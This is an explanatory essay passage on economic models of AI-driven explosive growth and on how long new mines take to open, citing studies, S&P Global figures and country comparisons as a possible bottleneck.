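Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reach a different conclusion using Bloom and colleagues' own estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises the economy's productivity by about 25%. If AI and robots could do all work, doubling the stock of machines, including AI researchers, would double output and also bring that 25% productivity gain. The economy would then produce about 2.5 times as much, which would let it build the next set of machines even faster. Growth would accelerate as long as doubling the machines alone raised output by more than about 60%. Erdil and Besiroglu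 still put the chance of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even.

More recent models disagree widely about timing. In a simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and only 5% of tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) finds that growth would reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continued past patterns of automation. Even if the whole economy automated as quickly as the computer industry has, growth in that model would not become unlimited until around 2060.

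The disagreement depends largely on how fast the hardest tasks become automated. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough, while Jones and Tonetti find that growth explodes only once machines take over the last tasks. Both models represent progress as an average, so neither can be used to estimate how soon a particular shortage would end.

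### How long it takes to open a mine

Even after an invention is ready, its makers may have to wait for metal. Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, analyses 232 mines and finds an average of 16 years between the discovery of a deposit and the start of production. The investment site Crux Investor gives a breakdown of S&P Global's similar average of 16.3 years:

| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
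| Discovery, exploration and studies | 12.3 years |
| From the end of studies to construction | 1.7 years |
| Construction to first production | 2.3 years |

Construction is only about a seventh of the total. Exploration is slow partly because geologists have to drill many holes to map an ore body, using the results of each round to plan the next. But the 12.3 years also include time when nobody is drilling because metal prices are low or the owner can't raise money. AI could speed up the mapping and the studies, and robots could run more drills at once.

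Differences between countries suggest that law and politics cause much of the delay. S&P Global's *United States Ranks Next to Last in Development Time for New Mines* (2024) gives an average development time of 29 years for the United States and 34 for Zambia. The Deep Dive reports 20 years for Australia but 10 to 15 for Ghana, Laos and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and attributes much of the American delay to lawsuits and overlapping regulations. Differences in geology probably can't explain the whole gap.

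Lead times seem to have grown as well. *From 6 years to 18 years* (Manalo, 2025) finds an average lead time of 17.8 years for mines that opened between 2020 and 2024, nearly three times the figure for the 1990s, and attributes the increase to longer exploration, permitting and financing. The choice of mines may exaggerate this increase. If the sample includes only deposits discovered since 1990, as Manalo's 2026 description suggests, no mine that opened in the 1990s could have taken more than ten years. Still, the early mines show that some deposits can go into production in about six years.

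A superintelligence could prepare a permit application in minutes, but it couldn't make a court or a local community approve it. Fukuyama makes a similar point about drinking water in poor cities, where engineers already know how to build a good system but residents, unions and finance ministers may resist it. Governments can remove these delays when they consider a project urgent, as the United States did during the war and the pandemic, but they may be less willing to do so for thousands of mines at once.

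Mining can grow quickly despite long delays, because miners can start more mines than they currently need. In an economy that doubled every year, demand would grow about fivefold during 2.3 years of construction. Building enough mines for that larger market would be expensive but possible. Over the full 16.3 years, demand would grow about 80,000-fold, and nobody could plan mines that far ahead. New mines could keep up with annual doubling only if exploration, permits and finance took months instead of years.
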